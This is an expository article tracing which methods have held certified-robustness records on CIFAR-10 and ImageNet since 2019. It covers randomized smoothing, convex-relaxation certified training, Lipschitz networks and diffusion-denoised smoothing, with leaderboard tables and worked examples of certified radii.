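# Which methods have led certified robustness on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet since 2019

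## What certified accuracy measures and how the leaderboard ranks it

A classifier has certified robustness when a mathematical proof shows that no change to the input below a stated size can alter its prediction. Researchers became interested in such proofs because anyone with access to a neural network trained to classify images can usually compute a change to a photograph, too faint for a person to notice, that makes the network misclassify it. Many defences against such changes have been proposed, but researchers have broken a good number of them with stronger attacks. A proof still holds against new attacks because it covers every change below the stated size.

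Researchers mostly compare methods on two collections of labelled photographs. CIFAR-10 contains 32-by-32-pixel colour pictures of ten kinds of animal and vehicle. ImageNet contains full-size photographs in 1,000 classes and is much harder. Since 2019, three families of methods have competed for the best certified results: randomized smoothing, certified training on computed bounds, and Lipschitz networks. Their ranking depends on the dataset, how changes to an image are measured, and the size of the change, so a figure like "54% certified" means very little without those details.

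### Perturbations and certificates

A classifier receives a CIFAR-10 image as a list of 3,072 numbers, one for each of three colour channels at each of 1,024 pixels. Image files store these values as whole numbers from 0 to 255. Papers on robustness divide them by 255, so they run from 0 to 1 and one brightness step is 1/255, or about 0.004. The classifier computes a score for each of the ten classes and predicts the class with the highest score. The margin is the highest score minus the second highest.

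An adversarial perturbation of a CIFAR-10 picture of a frog is a list of 3,072 small changes to the picture that make the classifier predict something other than "frog". In *SoK*, a survey of certified robustness, Li, Xie and Li (2020) assume the strongest kind of attacker, who knows the architecture and every parameter of the network. The only limit on this attacker is the size of the perturbation. This limit, called the radius, defines a region of permitted pictures around the original.

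A certificate is a proof that no picture in the region changes the prediction. Li and colleagues write the task as a minimisation. Among all permitted pictures x′, find the one on which the frog score has the smallest lead over some other class j. The prediction is safe if even that smallest lead is positive, for each of the nine wrong classes:

$$\min_{\|x'-x\|\le r}\big(f_{\text{frog}}(x')-f_j(x')\big)>0 \quad\text{for every } j\neq\text{frog}$$

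Here x is the original picture, r the radius and f the vector of scores. Solving this exactly is called complete verification, a search that, given enough time, finds either a proof or a counterexample. For ordinary networks built from ReLU units (units that pass positive values on and turn negative ones into zero), the problem is NP-complete, and the worst-case running time of the known methods grows exponentially with the size of the network. Most methods therefore compute a lower bound on the smallest lead, which is much quicker. A positive lower bound is still a valid proof, but a negative one is inconclusive, because the frog may have an adversarial perturbation or the bound may just be too loose. The bound can be very loose. With one widely studied relaxation, which replaces each unit by the tightest convex set around its behaviour, Li and colleagues report a provable radius 1.5 to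 5 times smaller than complete verification can prove.

Certificates can be deterministic or probabilistic. A deterministic method uses no sampling, so if it is sound, it never certifies an image that has an adversarial perturbation within the radius (rounding errors in computer arithmetic aside). A probabilistic method avoids certifying such an image with a stated probability, typically 99.9%.

Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) stress in *Lipschitz Thinking* that a certificate shows a prediction is stable, not that it is correct. If the classifier confidently mistakes a frog for a cat, a certificate guarantees only that it will also label every nearby image a cat. They also distinguish robustness from certifiability. A network may be very hard to fool even if there is no way to prove it, and a linear classifier is trivial to certify but may have radii too small for the certificates to be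 useful.

### Norms and the usual radii

A norm summarizes the 3,072 changes as one number. The L-infinity norm is the largest change to any single pixel value. Under an L-infinity radius of 2/255, the attacker may shift every value in the frog picture by up to two brightness steps, each in whichever direction does the most harm. The L2 norm is the Euclidean length of the perturbation, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. An L2 radius limits this length, so the attacker can change a few values a lot or all of them slightly.

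The table translates the usual radii into brightness steps on the frog picture.

| Norm and radius | Concentrated on as few values as possible | Spread evenly over all 3,072 values |
|---|---|---|
| L2, 36/255 (0.141) | one value by 36 steps | 0.65 steps each |
| L2, 0.25 | one value by 64 steps | 1.15 steps each |
| L2, 0.5 | one value by about 128 steps | 2.3 steps each |
| L2, 1.0 | one value from 0 to 255 | 4.6 steps each |
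| L2, 2.0 | four values from 0 to 255 | 9.2 steps each |
| L-infinity, 2/255 | no value by more than 2 steps | 2 steps each |
| L-infinity, 8/255 | no value by more than 8 steps | 8 steps each |

*Scaling provable adversarial defenses* (Wong, Metzen and colleagues, 2018) chose the L2 radius of 36/255 to give a region with roughly the same volume as the L-infinity region of radius 2/255. It multiplied the L-infinity radius by the square root of d/π, where d is the number of input values. The result is 36/255 only if d is 1,024, the number of pixels. With all 3,072 pixel values, the same formula gives about 63/255, so the chosen radius is smaller than its rationale implies. Later papers kept it, and it still has a separate leaderboard.

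The L-infinity radius of 8/255 comes from work on attacks and uncertified defences, where it is standard. Both L-infinity radii are far below 0.5, the radius at which an attacker can turn any image into uniform grey and make classification impossible.

On ImageNet, the usual L-infinity radius is 1/255, or one brightness step. The L2 radii are 0.5, 1.0 and 2.0, but the same L2 radius allows a smaller change per value than on CIFAR-10 because the images are larger. Classifiers usually take ImageNet photographs at 224 by 224 pixels, with three color values per pixel, for a total of 150,528 values. Spread evenly, an L2 radius of 1.0 changes each value by about two thirds of a brightness step, compared with 4.6 steps on a CIFAR-10 image.

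A certificate in one norm guarantees little in the other. If an attacker changes every value in the frog image by 8/255, the perturbation has an L2 length of 1.74, well outside an L2 certificate of radius 0.5 or even 1.0. In general, an L2 certificate of radius r guarantees an L-infinity radius of only r divided by the square root of the number of values in the image. The divisor is 55 for the frog and 388 for ImageNet, where an L2 radius of about 1.5 shrinks to a single brightness step. Some leaderboard entries rely on this conversion, which is valid but greatly reduces the radius.

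### Certified accuracy and clean accuracy

Clean accuracy is the share of unperturbed test images that the certified model classifies correctly. Certified accuracy, at a given norm and radius, is the share of test images that the model classifies correctly and whose prediction the method proves stable within that radius. Some papers call this certified robust accuracy (CRA) or verified robust accuracy (VRA). Others report the robust error, which is 100% minus the certified accuracy.

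For example, Wong and colleagues trained a network with a clean accuracy of 68.28% on CIFAR-10 and a certified accuracy of 53.89% at L-infinity 2/255. Out of 10,000 test images, it classified 6,828 correctly, 5,389 of them with a proof of robustness. For some of the other 1,439 correctly classified images, an adversarial perturbation within 2/255 probably exists. For the rest, the prediction is safe but the method failed to prove it. The two percentages don't show how many images are in each group.

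Certified accuracy is therefore a lower bound on the share of images that are correctly classified and stable. Attacks supply an upper bound, because an image is not stable if an attack on it succeeds. The gap between the bounds can be wide. At 8/255, the same paper reports a best single-network certified accuracy of 21.78%. The best uncertified defence it cites classified 47% of images correctly under the attacks of the day.

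Certified accuracy equals clean accuracy at radius zero and can only fall as the radius grows, since a proof for a large region covers every smaller region inside it. A method that leads at a small radius can be overtaken at a larger one by a method that starts lower but falls more slowly.

### How the three families produce certificates

Randomized smoothing adds random noise to many copies of an image, classifies each copy, and takes the majority vote. A small perturbation of the image barely changes the distribution of the noisy copies, so it cannot overturn a clear majority. Nobody can compute the vote over all possible noise, so the method estimates it from a sample, which is why its certificates are normally probabilistic.

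Certified training computes bounds on every unit in the network, layer by layer, starting from the range that the frog's pixel values may take. The final bounds give a worst case for the ten class scores, and training adjusts the network's weights to improve it. The bounds may be simple intervals or come from a convex relaxation, and the certificates are deterministic.

A Lipschitz network has a known limit on how fast its scores can change as the input changes. If its score for "frog" leads the next-highest score by a large margin, that limit means the image must change by at least a certain distance before the prediction can change. One pass through the network gives the margin, and therefore a deterministic certificate.

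A network's training has to suit the method used to verify it. A network trained to classify noisy images tends to have loose interval bounds, while one trained for tight interval bounds has not been trained to handle noise. Li and colleagues found that a verification method often certifies little on a network trained for a different method. Each record therefore depends on both the training method and the verification method, and it is hard to say how much each contributed.

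### The public leaderboard

The survey has a public companion leaderboard. Each board covers one combination of dataset, norm and radius, and ranks papers by certified accuracy. CIFAR-10 has boards at L-infinity 2/255 and 8/255 and at L2 36/255, 0.25, 1.0 and 2.0. Full-size ImageNet has boards at L-infinity 1/255 and at L2 1.0 and 2.0. Neither dataset has a board for L2 0.5, although papers often use that radius. The site also covers MNIST (handwritten digits), reduced versions of ImageNet, and the L1 norm, which adds up the sizes of all the changes.

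The maintainers take the figures from the papers and do not rerun the models. If a paper on smoothing has only a curve, they read the value off the graph. Anyone can propose an entry by editing a data file. Each entry is labeled deterministic or probabilistic, and both kinds are ranked together. A probabilistic result qualifies only if each certificate holds with at least 99.9% confidence. A full run over 10,000 test images would then contain at most about ten false certificates on average, or 0.1 percentage points, so this sampling error cannot explain a lead of several points.

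Li and colleagues offer the leaderboard as a record of progress. For a controlled comparison, they ran verification methods on the same networks and the same 100 test images in a separate benchmark. Published figures do not allow such a comparison. *CTBench* (Mao, Balauca and Vechev, 2025) criticizes certified-training papers for using different training schedules and verifiers and for tuning their baselines too little.

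A certificate at L2 radius 0.25 also covers radius 36/255 (about 0.141), so every result on the 0.25 board would also count on the 36/255 board. The maintainers do not copy these results across, to avoid duplication. In a September 2025 copy of the site, a Lipschitz network tops the 36/255 board with 78.1%, while a smoothed classifier tops the 0.25 board with 81%. The smoothed classifier is therefore also ahead at 36/255, although it is not listed there. The 36/255 board ranks only papers that chose to report that radius, and most of those are on deterministic methods, so someone who reads only that board could wrongly conclude that deterministic methods lead at small L2 radii.

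The newest entries in that copy date from 2024. For anything later one has to go to the papers themselves.

### The standings at the start of 2019

By publication date, a single paper led all three CIFAR-10 boards that had a serious entry at the start of 2019. In it, Wong and colleagues trained networks on convex-relaxation bounds. In earlier versions of the technique, computation grew with the square of the number of hidden units, which kept the networks very small. They replaced the terms that took the most computation with estimates from random projections, so that training computation grew only in proportion to the size of the network. One can still compute the bound exactly at test time, and the leaderboard lists the results as deterministic. Their largest CIFAR-10 network had 107,496 hidden units and about 4.2 million parameters, which was tiny for ordinary image classification in 2018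 but more than ten times the size of any network in earlier work on certified training.

| CIFAR-10 board | Certified accuracy, single network | Clean accuracy, same network | Certified accuracy, best cascade |
|---|---|---|---|
| L-infinity 2/255 | 53.89% | 68.28% | 63.59% |
| L-infinity 8/255 | 21.78% | 28.67% | 29.05% |
| L2 36/255 | 51.96% | 61.20% | 58.64% |

At 2/255 this was a large improvement over the previous best verified result of about 20%. At 8/255, however, the classifier's clean accuracy was only 28.67%, which is too low to be useful on ten classes, where random guessing gets 10%. Wong and colleagues traced the problem to the training objective, which penalises the network so heavily for possible worst cases that many of its filters shrink to zero and much of its capacity goes unused.

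The cascades in the last column were their remedy. A cascade is a series of networks, each trained on the images that the earlier ones could not certify. At test time, the first network that can certify the image supplies the label. Cascades have much higher figures, but the leaderboard ranks the single networks, which are preferable because a cascade's answer can change under a small perturbation even when each network's certificate is valid for that network. Suppose the first network certifies the frog. On a slightly perturbed frog it would still predict "frog", but it might no longer be able to certify that prediction. The image would then pass to the second network, which may certify "cat".

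Some newer methods were circulating before 2019. Interval bound propagation, for example, had been available as a preprint since October 2018, but the leaderboard dates it by its 2019 conference publication.

For years, deterministic methods could not certify useful robustness on ImageNet. In *Provable defenses against adversarial examples via the convex outer adversarial polytope*, Wong and Kolter (2017) called their method "completely infeasible" at that scale. Wong and colleagues acknowledged in their May 2018 follow-up that they still could not go beyond CIFAR-10 to ImageNet. Running time was not the only obstacle. Interval bounds can be computed quickly enough on an ImageNet-sized network, but by the last layer they are too wide to prove anything. As late as August 2022, Li and colleagues found that only smoothing-based methods could certify anything useful on full-size ImageNet. The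 leaderboard's one deterministic ImageNet entry under L2 dates from 2023.

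## Randomized smoothing under L2, 2019 to 2022

Randomized smoothing reached ImageNet first because its proof uses only the network's predictions on noisy copies of an image, so the network can have any size and architecture. Lecuyer and colleagues proved the first guarantee of this kind with inequalities from differential privacy (a theory of how much one person's record can affect a published statistic), and they trained the first ImageNet classifier with certificates. Bai Li, Changyou Chen and colleagues proved a stronger guarantee in 2018. Both guarantees were loose: a smoothed classifier is always more robust than they indicate. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, found the largest radius that can be guaranteed from these predictions alone. Later smoothing papers adopted their procedure and looked for better ways to train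 a network for it.

### From noisy votes to a certificate

Smoothing starts with an ordinary image classifier, the base network. Cohen and colleagues trained theirs on images with added Gaussian noise. The noise level, sigma, is its standard deviation. At sigma 0.5, each of the frog image's 3,072 values typically shifts by about 128 brightness steps, and the noise as a whole has an L2 length of about 28, far longer than any perturbation the certificate can cover. A network trained only on clean images can't be expected to classify such noisy images correctly. Certified accuracy fell when Cohen and colleagues trained at a different sigma from the one they used for voting, and too little training noise seemed to do more harm than too much.

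They certify the frog in four steps:

1. Draw 100 noisy copies of the picture and run the base network on each. The class with the most votes becomes the candidate, here "frog".
2. Draw 100,000 fresh noisy copies and count the votes for "frog".
3. Turn the count into a lower bound on the true probability of a "frog" vote, using a standard confidence interval for proportions. The bound is too high with a probability of at most 0.1%.
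4. Abstain if the bound is not above one half. Otherwise return "frog" and a radius.

The second step needs fresh copies because the winning class's share of the votes in the first step tends to be higher than its true share. An abstention counts against certified accuracy, just like a wrong answer.

The radius depends on sigma and on two probabilities. One is p_A, the lower bound for "frog". The other is p_B, an upper bound on the probability of a vote for the runner-up:

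$$R=\frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\Phi^{-1}(p_B)\right)$$

Here Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. It converts a probability into a position on the bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the mean, so 0.5 becomes 0, 0.9 becomes 1.28 and 0.99 becomes 2.33. Cohen and colleagues set p_B to 1 − p_A instead of estimating it separately, as if every other vote went to a single class. This reduces the certified radius only slightly, because most of the other votes usually do go to one class. The formula then simplifies to sigma times Φ⁻¹(p_A).

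Suppose sigma is 0.5 and about 90,300 of the 100,000 copies get the label "frog". The lower bound is then 0.9, and the radius is 0.5 × 1.28, or about 0.64. This radius covers a shift of almost three brightness steps in every value of the picture. With a lower bound of 0.99, only about a tenth as many copies would get other labels, but the radius would be 1.16, which is less than twice as large.

### Why the formula holds

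An attacker who adds a perturbation δ to the frog image moves the cloud of noisy copies by δ without changing its shape. The proof has to cover every base network that labels at least a share p_A of the original cloud "frog", so Cohen and colleagues looked for the one whose share of "frog" labels falls the most when the cloud moves.

Some points become more likely after the move and others less likely. The ratio of the new density to the old one rises steadily in the direction of δ and is constant on any plane perpendicular to it. The worst network therefore has its "frog" region where this ratio is lowest, which is everything behind one such plane. For the region to hold exactly a share p_A of the original cloud, the plane must lie Φ⁻¹(p_A) standard deviations in front of the original picture. The move brings the centre of the cloud closer to the plane by ‖δ‖/σ standard deviations, where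 ‖δ‖ is the L2 length of the perturbation. The share of "frog" votes falls to

$$\Phi\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\frac{\|\delta\|}{\sigma}\right)$$

By the same argument, the runner-up's share can rise to at most Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_B) + ‖δ‖/σ). "Frog" still wins if the first expression is larger than the second, and solving for ‖δ‖ gives the formula for R. A version of the Neyman-Pearson lemma from statistical hypothesis testing identifies the worst network. The L2 norm appears only because Gaussian noise spreads equally in every direction.

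*Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers* (Salman, Yang and colleagues, 2019) gave a shorter proof, which shows that Φ⁻¹ of the probability of a "frog" vote can change by at most 1/σ per unit of L2 distance. In this sense a smoothed classifier also has a known Lipschitz constant, although its scores have to be estimated by sampling.

Cohen and colleagues also proved that the formula is tight. For any perturbation longer than R, some base network has the same two probabilities and changes its prediction. Certifying a larger radius therefore requires more information about the network than its vote shares. Li and colleagues list only one tighter kind of certificate for smoothed classifiers, which also uses how the smoothed outputs change with the input (first-order information).

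A bound that is tight in this sense can still greatly underestimate the robustness of a particular smoothed network. Cohen and colleagues constructed a base classifier on a line that outputs "no" on a short interval around zero and "yes" everywhere else. With noise of the right width, "yes" is the more likely output at every point, so no perturbation can change the smoothed prediction. But at zero the majority can be so narrow that the certified radius is almost zero.

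### The cap on the radius

With 100,000 votes, no image can get a radius above about 3.8 sigma, even if the votes are unanimous. If every vote is "frog", one still can't rule out that the network would occasionally answer something else. The 99.9% lower bound on the probability of "frog" is 0.001 to the power of 1/100,000, or about 0.99993, and Φ⁻¹ of that is 3.81.

| Noise level | Largest possible radius with 100,000 votes |
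|---|---|
| 0.12 | 0.46 |
| 0.25 | 0.95 |
| 0.5 | 1.91 |
| 1.0 | 3.81 |

Increasing the votes from 100,000 to a million would take ten times the computation and raise the cap on the certified radius only to about 4.35 sigma. With 100,000 votes, a certificate at radius 2.0 needs a sigma above 0.52, and noise that strong removes much of the information the network needs for classification. On CIFAR-10, the clean accuracy of Cohen and colleagues' smoothed classifiers falls from 83% at sigma 0.12 to 47% at sigma 1.0.

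The summary table in their paper has an error. It lists the ImageNet classifier with 19% certified accuracy at radius 2.0 as having a sigma of 0.5 and a clean accuracy of 57%. The cap at that sigma is 1.91, so the certified accuracy at 2.0 must be zero. The detailed results in the appendix do give zero, and they show that the 19% belongs to the classifier with sigma 1.0, whose clean accuracy is 44%.

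Certification is slow because every image needs 100,000 runs of the network. On a single RTX 2080 Ti graphics card, it took 15 seconds per CIFAR-10 image and 110 seconds per ImageNet image. At that speed, the 50,000 ImageNet validation images would take about two months, so Cohen and colleagues certified every hundredth image, 500 in total. Salman and colleagues also used 500. With that sample size, each image counts for 0.2 percentage points, and a certified accuracy near 45% has a standard error of about two points.

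A prediction without a certificate is much faster. With 100 noisy copies of each image, an ImageNet prediction took 0.15 seconds, and the classifier got 65% of images right and abstained on 12%. Certified accuracy does not show that an attacker can make this faster procedure abstain. Inside the certified radius, the attacker can't make the wrong class win but can bring the vote close to a tie, and with a limited number of copies the procedure will then often abstain.

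### The comparison with earlier methods

Cohen and colleagues compared smoothing with three earlier approaches. The strongest was the convex-relaxation training of Wong and colleagues, which held the CIFAR-10 records at the start of 2019. A smoothed 110-layer network had higher certified accuracy than Wong and colleagues' released residual networks at every radius. Network size could explain that result, but smoothing still had higher certified accuracy at all but the smallest radii when the base network had the same small architecture as Wong and colleagues' network. Cohen and colleagues attributed this to smoothing being able to use the base network's full capacity, whereas Wong and colleagues' training leaves some capacity unused.

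The other two comparisons are weaker evidence. Smoothing outperformed a Lipschitz network by Tsuzuku and colleagues on SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers, and a relaxation method by Zhang and colleagues applied to a seven-layer CIFAR-10 network. But Cohen and colleagues note that their 20-layer base network was larger than the competing networks. Zhang and colleagues' method is also meant for networks with ordinary training, so its low figures don't show what a network trained for that verifier could have achieved.

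Cohen and colleagues certified 61% of CIFAR-10 images at radius 0.25, nine points more than Wong and colleagues' single network certified at the smaller radius of 36/255 (about 0.14). Cohen and colleagues' clean accuracy was also 16 points higher, at 77%. However, each of their certificates had up to a 0.1% chance of being wrong.

On ImageNet, Cohen and colleagues certified 49% of images at radius 0.5 and 37% at radius 1.0. On CIFAR-10, which has a hundredth as many classes, they certified only 22% at radius 1.0. Resolution explains at least part of this gap. If an image is twice as wide and twice as tall, and the noise has twice the sigma, averaging each two-by-two block of pixels produces the smaller image with the original sigma. A classifier that averages first therefore gets the same votes as on the smaller image, but its certified radius is twice as large because the radius is proportional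 to sigma.

### Adversarial training of the vote

Once the formula for the certified radius was settled, increasing the radius meant training a base network to predict the right class more consistently under noise. Cohen and colleagues had already suspected that plain training on noisy images could be improved.

Salman and colleagues used adversarial training, in which one attacks each training image first and then trains on the attacked version. Ordinarily the target of the attack is the network itself. They attacked the smoothed classifier instead:

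1. Draw a few noisy copies of the frog, between one and eight, and average the probabilities that the base network gives to "frog".
2. Change the picture slightly in the direction that lowers this average, staying within a fixed L2 distance of the original. Repeat this up to ten times with the same noise.
3. Add the noise to the resulting picture and train the base network to label it "frog".

It matters that the averaging comes before the logarithm in the loss function. Cohen and colleagues had tried an attack that computes the loss for each noisy copy and then averages the losses. That attack finds images whose individual noisy copies the base network classifies badly, rather than images that overturn the vote, and it was not effective. Salman and colleagues also found that adversarial training aimed at the base network alone gives noticeably lower certified accuracy at every radius.

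"Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers" (2019) kept Cohen and colleagues' architectures and certification procedure, so the gain comes from training. On ImageNet, certified accuracy rose from 49% to 56% at radius 0.5 and from 19% to 28% at radius 2.0. For CIFAR-10, the paper also tested pre-training on ImageNet and training with extra unlabeled images.

| CIFAR-10, certified accuracy at L2 radius | 0.25 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 2.0 |
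|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training on noisy images (Cohen and colleagues) | 61% | 43% | 22% | 7% |
| Adversarial training (Salman and colleagues) | 73% | 58% | 38% | 18% |
| with pre-training | 80% | 62% | 38% | 19% |
| with unlabeled images | 80% | 63% | 40% | 19% |
| with both | 81% | 63% | 37% | 18% |

Adversarial training alone raises certified accuracy by 11 to 16 points at every radius in the table. Extra data adds as much as 8 more at radius 0.25 and almost none at 2.0.

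Each figure is the best result from a large grid of settings, with up to 640 combinations on CIFAR-10. Salman and colleagues picked the winner separately for each radius by its certified accuracy on the test images, which inflates the result a little. But with 10,000 test images, the standard error is only half a point, so luck can't produce a gain of 16 points. They also found that the certified accuracy of their CIFAR-10 models was higher than the accuracy of Cohen and colleagues' models under actual attack, which is even harder to explain by selection.

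### Unlabeled images

The unlabeled images came from Carmon, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019), in *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness*. They reasoned that robustness requires stable predictions around natural images, which can be checked without knowing the correct label. They chose 500,000 images resembling the CIFAR-10 classes from 80 Million Tiny Images, the collection from which CIFAR-10 was selected by hand, and excluded any that were close to a test image. They then labeled the new images using an ordinary classifier trained on the 50,000 labeled ones.

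They trained the final network on all 550,000 pictures with an extra loss term that penalizes any difference between the network's output on a clean picture and its output on a noisy copy. At sigma 0.25, the unlabeled pictures added 3 to 5 points of certified accuracy, depending on the radius. At radius 0.435, certified accuracy rose from 58.6% to 63.8%. Clean accuracy also rose, from 77.9% to 80.7%, which is unusual for a change that improves robustness.

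The leaderboard lists Carmon and colleagues at 72% at radius 0.25, against 60% for Cohen and colleagues. Unlabeled data explains less than half of this difference. Without it, Carmon and colleagues' baseline was already well ahead because it used a different architecture, better settings and the extra loss term. Carmon and colleagues certified with 10,000 votes instead of 100,000, which lowers the cap on the certified radius to about 3.2 sigma, so if anything their figures are slightly too low.

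The benefit grows more slowly as unlabeled pictures are added, since 100,000 gave about half the gain of 500,000. Stronger data augmentation (random distortions of the labeled pictures) gave essentially no gain in robustness, so new pictures seem to help in a way that variations on the old ones can't.

### Training without attacks, and ensembles

Adversarial training with eight noisy copies and ten attack steps needs 80 additional passes through the network for every training image. In *MACER* (2020), Zhai and colleagues removed the attack and added a loss term that directly rewards a larger certified radius. They used a smooth approximation of the radius formula that gradient methods can optimize. On ImageNet at sigma 0.25, their classifier certified 57% of images at radius 0.5 with a clean accuracy of 68%, compared with 49% and 67% for plain training on noisy images.

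*MACER* also made more use of the average certified radius, which is the mean radius over all test images, with misclassified images counting as zero. This equals the area under the curve of certified accuracy against radius. Zhai and colleagues report better results on this measure than Salman and colleagues, with much faster training. At sigma 0.25, MACER training took 62 hours on CIFAR-10 and 118 hours on ImageNet.

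*Et Tu Certifications* (2023), a paper on attacks that exploit certificates, estimates that this kind of training increases the average certified radius by 10–20% and the computation needed for training more than tenfold. The computation estimate is compatible with *MACER*'s if the 2023 paper's baseline is plain training on noisy images, as it seems to be, because *MACER* compares with adversarial training.

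Consistency regularization (2020) is simpler. It penalizes the network when its outputs on several noisy copies of a picture differ from their average, which makes the vote more unanimous. To reduce overconfidence, SmoothMix (2021) uses an attack to move a picture towards another class, then trains on blends of the original and the attacked picture, with target labels that become less certain as the blend gets closer to the attacked one. On the leaderboard, both methods score below Salman and colleagues' method at CIFAR-10 radii 0.25 and 1.0, but consistency regularization is half a point ahead of it at 2.0.

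Two 2022 papers used ensembles, in which several base networks classify each noisy copy together. *Boosting Randomized Smoothing with Variance Reduced Classifiers* averages the networks' outputs, so the errors that individual networks make on a particular noise pattern partly cancel out and more copies get the right label. *On the Certified Robustness for Ensemble Models and Beyond* also trains the networks to have different gradients and wide margins, so that a perturbation that hurts one does less damage to the rest. Certification with three networks takes about three times as long as with one, because each network must process all 100,000 copies.

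### The sequence of records

The table lists each result that raised a smoothing record on the five L2 boards, up to the training methods of 2022. It excludes diffusion denoisers, which changed the ImageNet boards soon afterwards.

| Board | Method | Certified accuracy | Clean accuracy | Noise level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 0.25 | Cohen and colleagues, 2019 | 61% | 77% | 0.25 |
| | Carmon and colleagues, 2019 | 72% | 80.7% | 0.25 |
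| | Salman and colleagues, 2019 | 81% | – | – |
| CIFAR-10, 1.0 | Cohen and colleagues, 2019 | 22% | 66% | 0.5 |
| | Salman and colleagues, 2019 | 40% | – | 0.5 or 1.0 |
| CIFAR-10, 2.0 | Cohen and colleagues, 2019 | 7% | 47% | 1.0 |
| | Salman and colleagues, 2019 | 19% | – | 1.0 |
| | Consistency regularization, 2020 | 19.5% | – | above 0.52 |
| | Ensemble with diverse gradients, 2022 | 20.3% | – | above 0.52 |
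| ImageNet, 1.0 | Cohen and colleagues, 2019 | 37% | 57% | 0.5 |
| | Salman and colleagues, 2019 | 45% | – | 0.5 or 1.0 |
| ImageNet, 2.0 | Cohen and colleagues, 2019 | 19% | 44% | 1.0 |
| | Salman and colleagues, 2019 | 28% | – | 1.0 |
| | Ensemble with diverse gradients, 2022 | 30.4% | – | above 0.52 |

The leaderboard doesn't list clean accuracy or noise level, so those entries are dashes. Assuming the usual 100,000 votes, the sampling cap narrows down some of the missing noise levels. Salman and colleagues, however, report a clean accuracy of 86.2% for the CIFAR-10 model that did best at radius 0.435, where its certified accuracy was 68.2%.

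The table takes Cohen and colleagues' results from their paper. The leaderboard's maintainers read the values off graphs, so they list 60% instead of 61% on the first board and 39% instead of 37% for ImageNet at 1.0. The rise on ImageNet at 1.0 is therefore eight points, not the leaderboard's six.

Most of the progress happened in 2019. On three of the five boards, no training method in the next three years beat that year's record. On the other two, the later gains were small. Accuracy at radius 2.0 rose 1.3 points on CIFAR-10, compared with 12 points in 2019, and 2.4 points on ImageNet, compared with 9. If the ensemble's ImageNet result is also based on 500 images, the 2.4-point gain amounts to 12 images.

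The leaderboards somewhat understate the later methods on CIFAR-10, because the 2019 records there relied on extra data. Without it, Salman and colleagues reached 38% at radius 1.0, compared with 39.5% for the better of the two ensembles. At radius 0.25, they still led without extra data, with 73% compared with 71% for *MACER* and 70.6% for the better ensemble. Salman and colleagues used extra data only for CIFAR-10, so their 45% and 28% on ImageNet came from adversarial training alone, although the leaderboard attributes those results to unlabeled data too.

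## Diffusion denoisers and the smoothing records since 2022

The training methods of 2019 to 2022 all taught the base network to classify noisy images. An alternative is to remove the noise first and pass the cleaned image to an ordinary classifier. This worked poorly until researchers used the denoisers from diffusion image generators. In 2022, these denoisers raised the smoothing record on ImageNet at radius 1.0 from 45% to 67%. The gains on CIFAR-10 were smaller and came later.

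### Denoised smoothing

*Denoised Smoothing* (2020) puts a denoiser in front of a pretrained classifier and uses the two together as the base network. The vote and the radius formula work with any base network, so they stay the same. A bad denoiser lowers certified accuracy but can't make a certificate false.

The method required training a denoiser but not retraining the classifier. Training the denoiser to make the classifier's output on the denoised image match its output on the clean one worked better than training it to reproduce the clean pixels. The method still certified only 33% of ImageNet images at radius 0.5 and 14% at radius 1.0, far below Cohen and colleagues' 49% and 37%.

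In 2021, Lee became the first to connect diffusion models with smoothing, according to *Multi-scale Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (2023). Lee's ImageNet figures of 41% and 24% were better but still below those of plain training on noisy images.

### One denoising step and a large classifier

A diffusion model is an image generator that learns to undo the gradual addition of noise. In training, it receives a clean picture x mixed with Gaussian noise ε:

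$$x_t=\sqrt{\alpha_t}\,x+\sqrt{1-\alpha_t}\,\varepsilon$$

The timestep t sets the amount of noise. As t grows, α_t falls and less of the picture remains. The model learns to recover the clean picture at every timestep, so it can serve as the denoiser in denoised smoothing.

Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022), in *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, combined a public diffusion model with a public classifier. They process each noisy copy of the frog as follows:

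1. Add Gaussian noise of level sigma to the picture.
2. Find the timestep at which (1 − α_t)/α_t equals sigma squared, and multiply the noisy picture by √α_t. It now looks like one of the diffusion model's training inputs.
3. Run the diffusion model once and take its estimate of the clean picture.
4. Classify that estimate.

Carlini and colleagues then count the votes and compute the radius as before, but they halve the result because diffusion models use a different pixel scale. Pixel values run from −1 to 1 instead of the usual 0 to 1, which doubles all distances, so a sigma of 0.5 becomes 1.0. The matching timestep has an α_t of one half, where image and noise have equal weight.

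Diffusion denoising requires no additional training on noise, because the diffusion model has already been trained on images at every noise level and the classifier receives something close to an ordinary photograph. The same denoiser works for any sigma, whereas the earlier methods trained a separate network for each.

Carlini and colleagues used large models. For CIFAR-10, they used a diffusion model with 50 million parameters and a vision transformer with 87 million. The transformer was pretrained on ImageNet-21k, a much larger collection of photographs, and classifies 97.9% of clean CIFAR-10 images correctly. For ImageNet, they used a diffusion model with 552 million parameters and the classifier BEiT large, which has 305 million parameters and is 88.6% accurate on clean images.

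Part of the advantage over earlier denoisers comes from training on many noise levels, which evidently helps even when the denoiser is used at only one. Carlini and colleagues trained several diffusion models on CIFAR-10 and tested how well the transformer classified the denoised images. At sigma 0.5, its accuracy was 60.1% with a denoiser trained only at that level, 68.1% with one trained at three levels, and 72.3% with one trained on the full range.

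The method runs the diffusion model once, although image generators normally run it many times. In each of those repeated steps, the model estimates the clean picture, then mixes that estimate with the noisy picture and some fresh noise. Repeating this gives sharper pictures, but the fresh noise destroys information about the original, and the model fills the gaps with invented detail. A single step gives a blurry picture that is mostly faithful to the original, and the classifier is more accurate on it.

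### What one-step denoising achieved

The table compares Carlini and colleagues' results with the best earlier smoothing results. It also gives the clean accuracy of the model that produced each certified figure.

| Dataset and L2 radius | Best earlier smoothing result | One-step denoising, certified | One-step denoising, clean |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 0.25 | 81% | 79.3% | 91.2% |
| CIFAR-10, 0.5 | 63.4% | 65.5% | 91.2% |
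| CIFAR-10, 1.0 | 40% | 35.5% | 81.5% |
| ImageNet, 0.5 | 57% | 71.1% | 82.8% |
| ImageNet, 1.0 | 45% | 54.3% | 77.1% |
| ImageNet, 2.0 | 30.4% | 29.5% | 60.0% |
| ImageNet, 3.0 | 23.4% | 13.1% | 60.0% |

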